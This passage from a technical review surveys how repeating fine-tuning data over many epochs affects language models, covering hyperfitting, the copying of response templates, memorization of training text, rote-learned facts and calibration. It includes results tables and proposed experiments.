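The mechanism probably doesn't explain the fine-tuning results. A pretrained model's output layer doesn't start close to zero, and its layers have already grown together over a very long training run. In several of the small-network tasks, the network had to move on to a larger dataset to generalize well, whereas the fine-tuned models generalized after seeing only the small one. Liu and colleagues found no such speedup in the existing theory of linear regression, so if fine-tuning is close to linear in the change of weights, the effect should be weak. They cite Kopiczko and colleagues'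 results as a possible case but only hypothesize a connection to structured tasks such as formal reasoning. One test would be to tune each layer's learning rate in a one-epoch fine-tuning run and see whether the advantage of repetition shrinks.

### Why repetition eventually hurts in pretraining

In pretraining, repeating data helps at first but eventually hurts. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models for multiple epochs on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, and larger models reached the minimum sooner.

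Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a formula to hundreds of pretraining runs of up to 16 epochs. Its simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{[U(1+R)]^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

$L$ is validation loss, $N$ is now the number of weights in the model, $U$ is the number of unique tokens in the data, and $R$ is the number of epochs after the first. The other letters are fitted constants. Repetition lowers the third term, as fresh data would, but raises the fourth, the overfitting penalty. This penalty is larger for big models and small datasets. A more detailed version of the formula fits better, and in it the penalty grows faster than linearly with $R$.

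Lovelace and colleagues compared two formulas for choosing model size and number of epochs, given 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two computing budgets. The detailed formula gave 2.2 billion weights and 3 epochs, while an older formula that treats repeated tokens as new gave 700 million weights and 10 epochs. The trained models had perplexities of 17.7 and 20.4, respectively. Strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

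These results conflict with the fine-tuning experiments less than they seem to. The pretraining studies mainly measure how well models predict held-out text, and repetition hurt fine-tuned models by that measure too, since validation loss rose as the AIME and GPQA scores improved. The aims also differ, because a model in pretraining has to learn its vocabulary, grammar and facts from the data and has no existing ability for repetition to bring out.

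The pretraining formula shouldn't be used to choose the number of epochs for fine-tuning. In tests, the configurations it recommended had between one and five parameters per unique token, while Olmo3-7B, trained on 1,600 examples of at most 10,000 tokens, had more than 400. Model size also seems to have the opposite effect in fine-tuning, since Qwen3-4B peaked at 8 epochs and Qwen3-8B at 16, though the smaller model used a 50% higher learning rate.

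### From reasoning to traits

AIME and GPQA, the benchmarks that show the largest gains from repetition, can't establish whether repetition would make values and character traits more general or only more automatic. A model can reason at length on every question in these benchmarks without hurting its score, as long as it finishes, but a trait such as admitting uncertainty is sometimes the wrong response. The benchmarks also don't measure any loss of calibration, which research on over-memorization examines.

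Ren and colleagues included one measure related to honesty, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Automatic judges score each answer separately for truth and helpfulness. After eight epochs of mathematics, Qwen3-14B's truth score rose from 80.1% to 98.2%, while its helpfulness barely changed. But Qwen3-1.7B's truth score also rose, from 69.9% to 98.0% after one epoch, while its helpfulness fell from 68.7% to 42.4% and its responses grew to an average of 26,800 tokens. A response that never reaches an answer makes few false statements, so a model that rambles can appear honest on this test. The same mathematics training also made the larger models less safe, so better reasoning doesn't guarantee better conduct.

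A developer could still apply the fixed-update design to traits by training one model for 64 epochs on 100 replies that admit uncertainty and another for one epoch on 6,400 such replies, with the same mix of subjects and formats in both sets. The developer could then compare both models on obscure and easy questions about subjects absent from the training data.

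## Text generated by models trained to near-zero loss

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 2,000 short passages until the training loss was close to zero, a procedure they call hyperfitting. To test whether the models would recite the passages in response to new prompts, the researchers searched the output for text from the passages. The models rarely recited them, and people liked the models' writing much better than before this training.

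### Less repetition after 20 epochs

Models without assistant training often get stuck in loops under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. Given the start of a story about a family vacation, the small model TinyLlama repeated "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" until it reached the length limit. The usual remedy is to sample tokens at random.

Carlsson and colleagues further trained existing language models on 256-token passages from a fiction collection. They updated all the weights for 20 epochs in batches of eight, or 5,000 updates, at a very low learning rate of 0.000001. The data had no prompts or responses, and nobody had written the passages to teach a trait.

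The team then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, and had it write the next 224 tokens using greedy decoding. Three annotators compared each continuation with the original human one. In the table, preference is the share of judgements in which an annotator preferred the model's text or rated the two equally good. Because ties count, a model that wrote as well as the human authors would score above 50%. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number, here over the last 96 tokens. Perplexity is measured on the 32-token openings.

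| Model | Preference, before and after | Type-token ratio, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9%, 34.3% | 0.17, 0.60 | 245, 467 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1%, 45.2% | 0.32, 0.61 | 34, 545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6%, 42.9% | 0.35, 0.63 | 36, 389 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4%, 52.4% | 0.51, 0.62 | 29, 255 |

After hyperfitting, TinyLlama scored about as well as an original model more than 60 times its size. But greedy decoding is a weak baseline. With random sampling, the original TinyLlama scored 21.1% and the original 8B Llama 38.5%, and hyperfitting improved on those scores by 13 and 4 points, respectively.

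Perplexity rose because repetition had made the models overconfident. On the full texts, the average probability the 8B Llama gave its top token went from 48% to 74%. In a sentence about Manchester City, it gave "United" a probability of 93% after "Manchester", although neither word appears in the training passages.

### Looking for copied passages

For each generated text, Carlsson and colleagues found the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training passages. The average length rose from 4.0 tokens to 5.8 for the 8B Llama and changed about as much for the other two models they checked, TinyLlama and DeepSeek. The models occasionally recited training text, and the longest match was 40 tokens, but fewer than 2% of the texts had a match longer than 10.

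They also built a "citation blocker". Whenever the last five tokens match a sequence in the training passages, it waits for the current word to end and then sets the probability of the passage's next token to zero. Preference scores with the blocker were 35.0% for TinyLlama, 44.1% for DeepSeek and 41.2% for the 8B Llama, all within two points of the scores without it. The standard error of a score based on 300 texts can be nearly three points, so these differences are no larger than chance would produce, and recited text can't account for the improvement.

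Shorter borrowings were common when the prompt resembled the training data. With fiction prompts, the share of the 8B Llama's texts with a match longer than five tokens rose from 38% to 85%. With Wikipedia prompts it stayed at 4%, and with news prompts it rose from 8% to 29%. This looks like a small template effect, in which fiction prompts bring out stock phrases from the fiction passages. Blocking the phrases barely reduced the general improvement, so that improvement must have another source.

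A search for exact matches can miss near-copies. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* that a model prevented from writing exact matches may write close paraphrases instead, with different punctuation or a synonym. Carlsson and colleagues partly checked for this with BLEU, a similarity score from 0 to 100 that tolerates small edits. They took each generated text's highest score against any stretch of the training data, and these scores averaged 3.6 for the hyperfitted 8B Llama and 1.9 for the original.

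Neither measure detects copied sentence structure. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as the one shared by "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which have only one word in common. They found that 76% of the recurring patterns in model-generated text also occur in pretraining data. To apply this to hyperfitting, one would count the patterns that are frequent in the 2,000 passages and in the hyperfitted model's output but rare in the original model's. The output would also need to be compared with text outside the fine-tuning set, because fine-tuning can make a model reproduce long passages of books it memorized in pretraining, as Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

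### How much the training passages matter

If the models had learned their new behavior from the passages' content, the choice of passages should have had predictable effects. Carlsson and colleagues varied the order, genre and number of the passages.

Training the 8B Llama on the same passages in a different order, with the same random seed, changed its top token about 30% of the time, even when only two passages were swapped. In *Beyond Temperature*, hyperfitted versions of four small models differed from their originals on 37% to 46% of tokens. The comparison is rough because the models and training lengths differ, but it suggests that many individual word choices are accidents of training. A developer who notices a new turn of phrase after heavy fine-tuning can train a second model on the same data in a different order to help check whether the phrase comes from the data.

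The second experiment compared genres. The table shows preference scores for the 8B Llama.

| Training passages | Fiction prompts | Wikipedia prompts | News prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 26.0% | 24.8% |
| Fiction | 41.0% | 40.4% | 40.8% |
| Wikipedia | 55.5% | 52.6% | 44.5% |
| News | 59.3% | 77.2% | 62.6% |

Training on fiction helped about as much with news and Wikipedia prompts as with fiction prompts, so the effect passes the changed-subject test. Training on news passages helped most with every kind of prompt, including fiction. Each row is one model, and the shuffling result shows how much two runs can differ, so the ranking of genres might change if the experiment were repeated.

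In the third experiment, the team trained TinyLlama on fewer passages but kept the number of updates at 5,000. The type-token ratio stayed above 0.50 until the training set was cut to eight passages. Sixteen passages contain 4,096 tokens, and 5,000 updates repeat them 2,500 times. With eight passages, every batch is the same, which may be why the effect collapsed. Nobody judged the quality of these texts, and a high type-token ratio doesn't guarantee it, since a string of random words would score close to 1.

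In hyperfitting, the passages seem to matter mostly as examples of text that doesn't loop. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), by contrast, the memorized content carried over to ordinary prompts. A model learned facts by rote with a meaningless token, then used them when prompted normally after a little further fine-tuning.

### A different ranking of words

Since hyperfitted models are so confident, they might simply be the original models with a lower temperature. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides a model's raw score $z_i$ for each token before the scores become probabilities:

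$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as probable at temperature $T = 1$ and 5.4 times as probable at $T = 0.59$. Lowering the temperature increases this ratio but doesn't change which token is more probable.

*Beyond Temperature* tested this explanation on TinyLlama, with 2,000 passages and 260 epochs instead of 20. The team lowered the original model's temperature to about 0.59, which matched its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over tokens, to that of the hyperfitted model. The type-token ratio was 0.397 for the adjusted original and 0.684 for the hyperfitted model. (The original scored 0.400 without the adjustment. These ratios cover longer stretches of text than the earlier ones, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

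The first half of this result follows from the formula, since greedy decoding always takes the top token and temperature can't change which token that is. The measurements of rank are more informative. In a sample of 256 decisions, the hyperfitted model chose the original model's top token 60.9% of the time, a token the original ranked second to tenth 26.2% of the time, and one it ranked below tenth 12.9% of the time. Most of the tokens promoted from second to tenth place were near-synonyms or stylistic variations. Only a small fraction of those promoted from below tenth avoided a repetition, so hyperfitting does more than penalize recently used words.

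The words that hyperfitting promotes must depend on the context, because promoting a fixed list of words made the text more repetitive. To test this simpler explanation, the team took the 500 tokens whose rank had improved most, calculated how much their scores had risen on average, and added a fraction of that rise to the original model's scores at every step. Adding half of the rise increased the share of repeated two-token sequences from 0.588 to 0.706, while the hyperfitted model's share was 0.136. The team never added the full rise, but repetition was already getting worse well before that point.

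Carlsson and colleagues proposed a more general explanation, which they call "top-rank encouragement". A model with a moderate loss can still rank poor candidates near the top, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. When the loss is close to zero, the correct token has nearly all the probability, so no poor candidate can rank above it. They suggest that a model can learn a general habit of putting acceptable tokens first, which carries over to new text. The rank measurements are compatible with this but don't show that a near-zero loss causes the habit.

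### Changes in the last layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers called blocks, and it uses the output of the last block to predict the next token. *Beyond Temperature* compared the internal activity of the original and hyperfitted TinyLlama after each of its 22 blocks. The early blocks changed little. The distance between the two models' activity was 22.0 after block 21 and 81.6 after block 22.

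The activity also spread over more directions. The team measured this with the participation ratio, which is the effective rank $R_0$ from the theory of benign overfitting, applied to the model's activity instead of its inputs. In the last block, the ratio was 80.8 higher in the hyperfitted model. It rose by 18 to 36 in the last block of three other small models. The team argues that the extra directions help the model separate rare words that it previously treated alike.

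Measurements like these can't show whether the last block causes the change in behavior, so the team also trained models with LoRA in only the last five blocks. The table gives type-token ratios.

| Model | Original | All weights | LoRA, all blocks | LoRA, last five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.400 | 0.684 | 0.508 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.315 | 0.434 | 0.575 | 0.591 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.311 | 0.626 | 0.634 | 0.600 |
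| Gemma-2-2B | 0.276 | 0.610 | 0.559 | 0.608 |

For three of the models, changing only the last five blocks worked about as well as changing the whole model, or better. But for TinyLlama, the model behind most of the analysis, it produced only a quarter of the full gain in type-token ratio. Hyperfitting also doesn't always stop looping. When the team trained all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights, its type-token ratio rose, but its share of repeated two-token sequences barely fell, from 0.660 to 0.652.

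Heavy training on a small dataset may affect more than the choice of words even if it mainly changes the late blocks, because those blocks receive whatever the earlier ones have computed. If the earlier blocks encode that the model lacks an answer, a change in the last five could be enough to make its output reflect that. The location of a change is therefore weak evidence about whether it is a template or a disposition.

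### A trait of style

These experiments show that near-total memorization can change a model's behavior on text unlike its training data without making it recite that data. The worked example with a trait and a format suggests why the trait of not looping spreads so easily. None of the passages loop, whatever their subject, so the model has no narrower feature to learn instead. The worked example also predicts that a model learns what its training examples share before it learns what is peculiar to each, and in *Beyond Temperature* the type-token ratio of LLaMA-3.2-3B nearly doubled by epoch 20 and peaked between epochs 80 and 140, long before training ended.

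It is less clear that memorization is needed. Carlsson and colleagues saw improvement after only a few epochs, and they did not compare their results with a single epoch on 40,000 different passages, which would also take 5,000 updates. Pretraining on fresh text had left the same models prone to loops, so a little more of it might not help, but the comparison would show whether it does.

The trait also has little to do with whether the text is true. Asked to continue a passage about the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution, the hyperfitted 8B Llama wrote a lively account that said the Senate defeated the amendment in 1804 and the states ratified it in late 1805. The states actually ratified it in 1804, as the original model had written, though the original made other mistakes, such as saying that a senator who died in 1806 fought in the War of 1812. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge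 test, hyperfitting lowered the 8B Llama's accuracy from 66.6% to 60.2% and DeepSeek's from 49.4% to 48.4%.

Models with assistant training have less to gain from hyperfitting. The chat version of DeepSeek 7B already had a type-token ratio of 0.56, against 0.32 for the base model, and hyperfitting raised it only to 0.63. Looping remains a problem in models that write long chains of thought. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that every open reasoning model tested looped at low temperature. One small model looped in 30% of its greedy responses to competition problems, while the larger model that had produced its training data looped in 4%. The paper calls raising the temperature a stopgap, because it reduces looping but leaves responses longer than necessary.

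Neither hyperfitting paper tests the models on text that should repeat, such as the chorus of a song, a multiplication table or the standard clauses of a contract. A model that had learned to choose fitting words would repeat the chorus, while one that had learned only to vary its words would rewrite it. A similar test for a model trained to admit uncertainty would be to ask it something well known, such as when the Second World War ended.

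## Evidence that fine-tuned models copy the form of their training responses

Hyperfitted models seldom recite their training passages, but a model can copy the form of its training responses without repeating any of their sentences. The main studies of this copying did not compare different numbers of epochs, so they are evidence about whether fine-tuning instills templates, but only indirect evidence about whether repetition makes the problem worse. Studies of verbatim memorization and of facts learned by rote did vary the amount of repetition.

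### Copied words and copied length

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) define pattern copying as when a model learns to mimic the characteristics of the responses in its fine-tuning data. They divide it into tone imitation, in which the model reuses words from the data, and style imitation, in which it copies broader traits such as length and structure. They fine-tuned several models from 2023, mainly Llama 2, on datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, always for three epochs.

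To see what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers compared each fine-tuned model with its original token by token. The fine-tuned model wrote a response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the original model the same prompt and preceding tokens, then checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen. They called a token unshifted if the original model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

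LoRA shifted few tokens, mostly near the start of sentences, in words such as "However" and "typically". Full fine-tuning shifted more tokens, of every kind and throughout the sentence. For a model trained on 52,000 examples, a string search of the fine-tuning data found 81% of the words that began with a shifted token. This is weak evidence of copying without the same percentage for words that fine-tuning did not shift, because 52,000 responses contain most common English words.

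False statements provide better evidence. Human experts examined 1,000 phrases that fully fine-tuned models had made up, and traced 87% of them to training examples about a similar concept. For models trained with LoRA, they traced only 13.9% of 500 phrases. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model took part of its answer from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The experts judged these links by reading, and a determined reader can find a vaguely similar example for many phrases, but that alone wouldn't produce such a large gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA.

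LoRA may have shifted tokens so little partly because its learning rate was low. Ghosh and colleagues used 0.00005 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which is close to the best value that O'Neill and colleagues later found for full fine-tuning but about a twentieth of the best value for LoRA. But LoRA shifted tokens just as little on the largest dataset, where three epochs gave about 30,600 updates, so the low learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

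A low count of shifted tokens also doesn't mean that the change is shallow, because the method shows where a response departs from the original model but not what triggers the departure. Suppose a model learns to begin some replies with "I'm not certain". Perhaps only the first token or two would count as shifted, because the original model would also continue with an admission of uncertainty once given "I'm not". The count would be the same whether the model writes those words after every history question or only when it lacks the answer.

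The clearest case of copied form comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LIMA's 1,000 examples, many of which have long, expert answers. Training lasted three epochs, or 96 updates, a fifth of the number in the original LIMA run. The model also wrote long, detailed answers, whether or not it had the knowledge to fill them. It often began with correct facts and then added false ones.

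The team then had GPT-4 shorten all 1,000 responses and trained another model on the short versions. This model answered briefly, made up less, and scored higher on factuality and helpfulness, though its answers lacked depth. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must come from the responses, probably from their length.

Both models seem to have copied the length of their training responses. If they had learned to give as much detail as they could support, they would have written long responses on subjects they knew and short ones on the others. The result is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, since fine-tuning supplied a format but not the knowledge to fill it. The small reasoning models similarly learned to write long traces without reasoning better. The result also shows that models can copy length without heavy repetition of the training data.

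### Answers that shrink when commas are banned

If a model's thoroughness depends on a familiar form, disturbing the form should make its answers less thorough. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, tested this by asking seven finished assistants 40 questions, such as how vaccines protect against disease, with and without an extra instruction to avoid something trivial. GPT-4o scored the two answers side by side, each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The table shows how much the average score fell for four of the models.

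| Banned | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 23.5% | 31.0% | 42.1% | 71.0% |
| Semicolons | 12.8% | 25.6% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| The word "the" | 20.4% | 24.2% | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| Bullet points and lists | 2.8% | 16.8% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Commas, bullet points and lists | 10.9% | 26.6% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| Average of all eight bans | 17.4% | 25.9% | 31.0% | 48.1% |

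Qwen answered a question about vaccines in 402 words normally and in 55 when it had to avoid the word "the". GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, did no better than the open models. Its average answer shrank from 472 words to 216, and the judge preferred the unrestricted answer in 99% of comparisons. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lost 34.7%.

Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering also compared 960 pairs of answers from the three smaller open models in the table, without knowing which answers had a restriction. They rated the restricted answers lower for comprehensiveness, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the automatic scores. Ratings of presentation fell less. The restricted answers also scored lower for conciseness even though they were much shorter, so the raters may have favored the fuller answer on every measure.

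Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in the ordinary answers to eight questions and check how many appeared in the restricted ones. An average of 49.8% did. This figure probably overstates the loss, because any second answer to a question will omit some of what the first one said. Mistral's answers without bullet points, for example, contained only 59% of the claims in its ordinary answers, even though they were 5% longer and the judges found them about equally comprehensive. Compared with that 59%, the averages of 54% for Mistral and 57% for Llama indicate small losses, and only Qwen's 38% indicates a large one. For Mistral and Llama, the evidence of lost content comes mainly from the ratings.

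The average drop was 3.5% when GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, but 23.4% when it saw both answers together. A developer who scores each checkpoint's responses separately could easily miss such a loss.

### Templates or learned planning

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a narrow set of response templates, and that the model gives a minimal answer instead when a ban removes a token those templates require. Their main evidence is a comparison with base models, which have had no assistant training. Under the same eight bans, comprehensiveness fell by 8% for Llama's base model and 11% for Mistral's, and rose by 7% for Qwen's.

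Assistant training therefore seems to introduce most of the fragility, but the control has two weaknesses. The base models' ordinary answers scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the assistants, so their scores had less room to fall. The base models may also have failed to follow the ban. The paper reports that the Llama and Qwen assistants followed it about 95% of the time but gives no such figure for the base models.

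The results for different bans also fit poorly with the idea that bans do damage by blocking a template. Lists are the most visible part of an assistant's usual layout, yet banning them did the least damage. Banning semicolons did much more damage, although most answers don't need them. In all four models, banning both commas and lists did less damage than banning commas alone. If the damage came from missing tokens, banning more of them shouldn't reduce it. However, the ban on lists also included an instruction to write in "flowing prose paragraphs", which specifies the kind of answer to give.

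A simpler explanation is that the model picks a kind of answer based on how the whole prompt looks, and an odd restriction suggests a short one. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also speak of a "planning failure". As evidence, they had the models answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". Llama's rewritten answers kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the ban applied from the start. The figures were 91% and 52% for Mistral, and 59% and 13% for Qwen. The models evidently have the knowledge and can express most of it under the ban. But the rewritten vaccine answer kept the draft's numbered steps and headings, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have planned a full answer in another form.

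Another experiment used the model's internal activity before it began writing to predict the length of its answer, and explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length. However, the prompts included versions with and without a ban, so a method that only detected the ban would predict length well in any model whose answers the ban shortens. The prediction failed in the base models, but they had only 30 prompts instead of 120.

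In the most realistic test, the extra sentence told the model to skip greetings and openers such as "Certainly!" and start with the substance. Qwen's answers fell from 448 words to 113. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that the opener triggers the long, structured response that follows. The instruction could also have shortened the answers by implying a request for brevity. Keeping the instruction but inserting the opener by hand, then letting the model continue, would help distinguish these explanations.

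On either explanation, how thoroughly these models answer depends partly on the form of the prompt, as it would if they had memorized a template. A question about vaccines deserves an equally detailed answer with or without commas. But the rewriting experiment is also consistent with a tendency to answer fully that the instruction masks, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The study also doesn't link this sensitivity to the prompt to small datasets or many epochs, since it involved no training and the seven assistants had gone through large and varied post-training. A developer could easily get evidence about that link by running the comma test on checkpoints from epochs 1 and 15 and comparing how much the answers shrink.

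### Sentence patterns that stand for a subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, built a surface cue into their training data. They took facts derived from Wikipedia, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording neutral, writing, for example, that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They trained three sizes of the OLMo 2 model on 21,606 examples for three epochs and did not test other numbers of epochs.

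They then tested each model on facts written in the sentence pattern for that kind of fact and in a pattern borrowed from another kind. They also changed the words while keeping the parts of speech, or paraphrased the sentence to remove the pattern. Each cell gives accuracy with the fact's own pattern, then with a borrowed one. The last row uses paraphrases of those patterns.

| Wording | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
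|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93%, 42% | 92%, 51% | 94%, 40% |
| Synonyms | 91%, 40% | 91%, 43% | 93%, 42% |
| Opposites | 90%, 41% | 90%, 49% | 93%, 56% |
| Random words | 24%, 25% | 22%, 27% | 13%, 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53%, 44% | 75%, 63% | 84%, 50% |

Accuracy fell by roughly half when a fact appeared in a pattern borrowed from another kind of fact, but replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference if the pattern was right. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "Spain" in the pattern used for countries and with "province" in the pattern used for saying what kind of thing something is.

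"Province" is a reasonable answer, though. A sentence that says only that Catalonia is associated with something doesn't indicate which fact the tester wants. In the training data, the form of the sentence was the main clue, and the model learned to use it. The uniform case in the worked example is similar, because nothing in its data separates the trait from the format. The experiment shows that a model readily learns a surface cue when it has no better one, but not that it would prefer that cue to a clear question.

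The trigger must include some of the wording as well as the grammar, because random words in the correct sequence of parts of speech reduced accuracy to between 13% and 24%. Larger models handled paraphrases better, at least when the original pattern belonged to the right kind of fact.

To look for the same effect in finished models, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of tasks with fixed prompt wordings. For each item, they labeled a wording familiar if the model answered correctly with it and foreign if not, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. In classifying the sentiment of short messages, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on the familiar group and 48% on the foreign group, GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

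This sorting could produce the gap by itself. A model that fails on one wording will probably fail on a near copy of it, whatever the reason for the first failure. Sorting the wordings by their frequency in the training data would avoid this problem but requires access to the data. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence, and it supports their advice to vary sentence structure within each subject. For 100 replies about obscure history, that means varying the grammar of the questions as well as their topics.

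### How much training text a model can recite

Verbatim memorization is easier to measure than copied form. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs, and measured memorization after each epoch. They gave the model the first 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a passage from a training example, let it continue with its most probable tokens, and counted the example as memorized if the model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly.

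Memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before validation perplexity or task performance had reached its best value. A model saved at its lowest validation loss may therefore already recite some of its training data. Larger models memorized more examples. Without countermeasures, the average share was 12% at 2.8 billion parameters, 22% at 12 billion and 26% at 70 billion. Names, questions and medical phrases, which tend to follow fixed forms, were among the most often memorized, while phrases from news and reviews were among the least.

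Slack and Al Moubayed found an early warning sign of memorization, which is the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the model's continuation that also appear in the original, in any order. Examples that the model would memorize in the next epoch usually scored well above the rest. Stopping training when the average score reached 20% cut memorization in Llama 3 8B from 18% to 8%, but lowered task performance by about 9 points. Penalizing overconfident predictions of such sequences cut memorization to 5% and lowered performance by about 4.5 points. Like the citation blocker in the hyperfitting experiments, the score detects only exact strings.

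LoRA often leads to less recitation than full fine-tuning. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers for 10 epochs and varied the number of copies of each text from 1 to 20 while keeping the dataset size fixed. With 20 copies, the model was trained on each text 200 times. A plagiarism detector flagged more than half of the smallest model's samples as paraphrases of training text when the model was fully fine-tuned, and almost none when it was trained with LoRA.

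Wang and Li started generation from a single start token, however, so their test shows what a model recites unprompted, not what someone could extract by supplying the start of a text. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorization after 20 epochs of LoRA. In the same experiments, joining several examples into one long training sequence greatly reduced memorization. Memorization therefore depends on other training details as well as on whether LoRA is used.

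A model that recites less of its training data may still use templates just as often. In the eight-epoch runs by O'Neill and colleagues, LoRA damaged instruction following as much as full fine-tuning did.

### Facts learned by rote and then put to use

The best counter-evidence comes from *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. The researchers invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who someone's mother is or who wrote a book. They first trained a model on each fact only as two names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then trained it briefly on ordinary questions about some of the same facts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Finally, they asked it about all the facts, using wordings absent from both rounds of training.

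The researchers varied repetition directly. In the table, a 1.5-billion-parameter model first memorized 100 facts about authors, then trained for one epoch on 50 of them in a single ordinary wording. The last two columns show how it performed on new wordings.

| Epochs of rote training | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy, new wordings | Probability of the right answer, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
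| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

After six epochs, the model recalled every fact in its original form, but further repetition still made the facts easier to use in other forms. After 10 or 20 epochs of rote training, a second phase of eight epochs on a single fact in a single wording brought accuracy with new wordings to about 75%. The knowledge also carried over to questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Unrelated questions about the same people didn't bring out the memorized names, so the model hadn't simply learned to produce the second name whenever it saw the first.

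The second phase was essential, however. After 20 epochs of rote training alone, accuracy on ordinary questions averaged only 36% across the five relations. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* also shows that adding a second wording in the second phase helped more than training on ten times as many facts. With one wording, accuracy was 58% after training on 10 facts and 79% after 100. With two wordings, it was 88% after only 10 facts. Ordinary fine-tuning without a rote phase also reached about 90% when it used ten wordings, but it needed twice as many training tokens.

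The benefits were weaker when the model had to reason with the facts. One test required it to combine two facts that it had learned separately. Its accuracy was 14% with no rote training and after 5, 10 or 15 epochs of it, then 36% after 20. This gain could be an accident of one run because it appeared only at the last point, and accuracy on the multiple-choice version was 16% after both 15 and 20 epochs. With both facts in the prompt, the model answered 95% of these questions correctly.

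These experiments show that a model can use information in other forms even after heavy repetition in one rigid form, but they don't show the same for traits. The answer to a question about Gene Finley's mother is the same however the question is worded, while a model learning to admit uncertainty must also learn when not to. The second phase also included an explanation of what the meaningless token stood for, which a set of uniform history replies does not contain.

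A few varied examples might help a model generalize a trait after rote training. To test this, a developer could train one model for 15 epochs on the 100 history replies, then for one epoch on 10 replies about other subjects and in other formats, half of them confident answers to easy questions. A second model would train only on those 10 replies. If the first model admitted uncertainty more often than the second on unanswerable drug questions, without hedging more on easy ones, the rote phase would have helped it generalize the trait, as it did with facts.

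## Loss of calibration and variety in over-trained models

A model that has learned facts by rote can still use them in new wordings, but it may not be able to tell when an answer is likely to be wrong. Repeating the training data many times can make the model overconfident and reduce the variety in its answers to the same question, even if accuracy stays the same. Overconfidence is a particular problem when the model is being trained to have a trait such as admitting uncertainty.

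### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ answers by confidence into bins $B_1$ to $B_M$, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

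Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 45 of those (75%) are right. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.65, and 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$.

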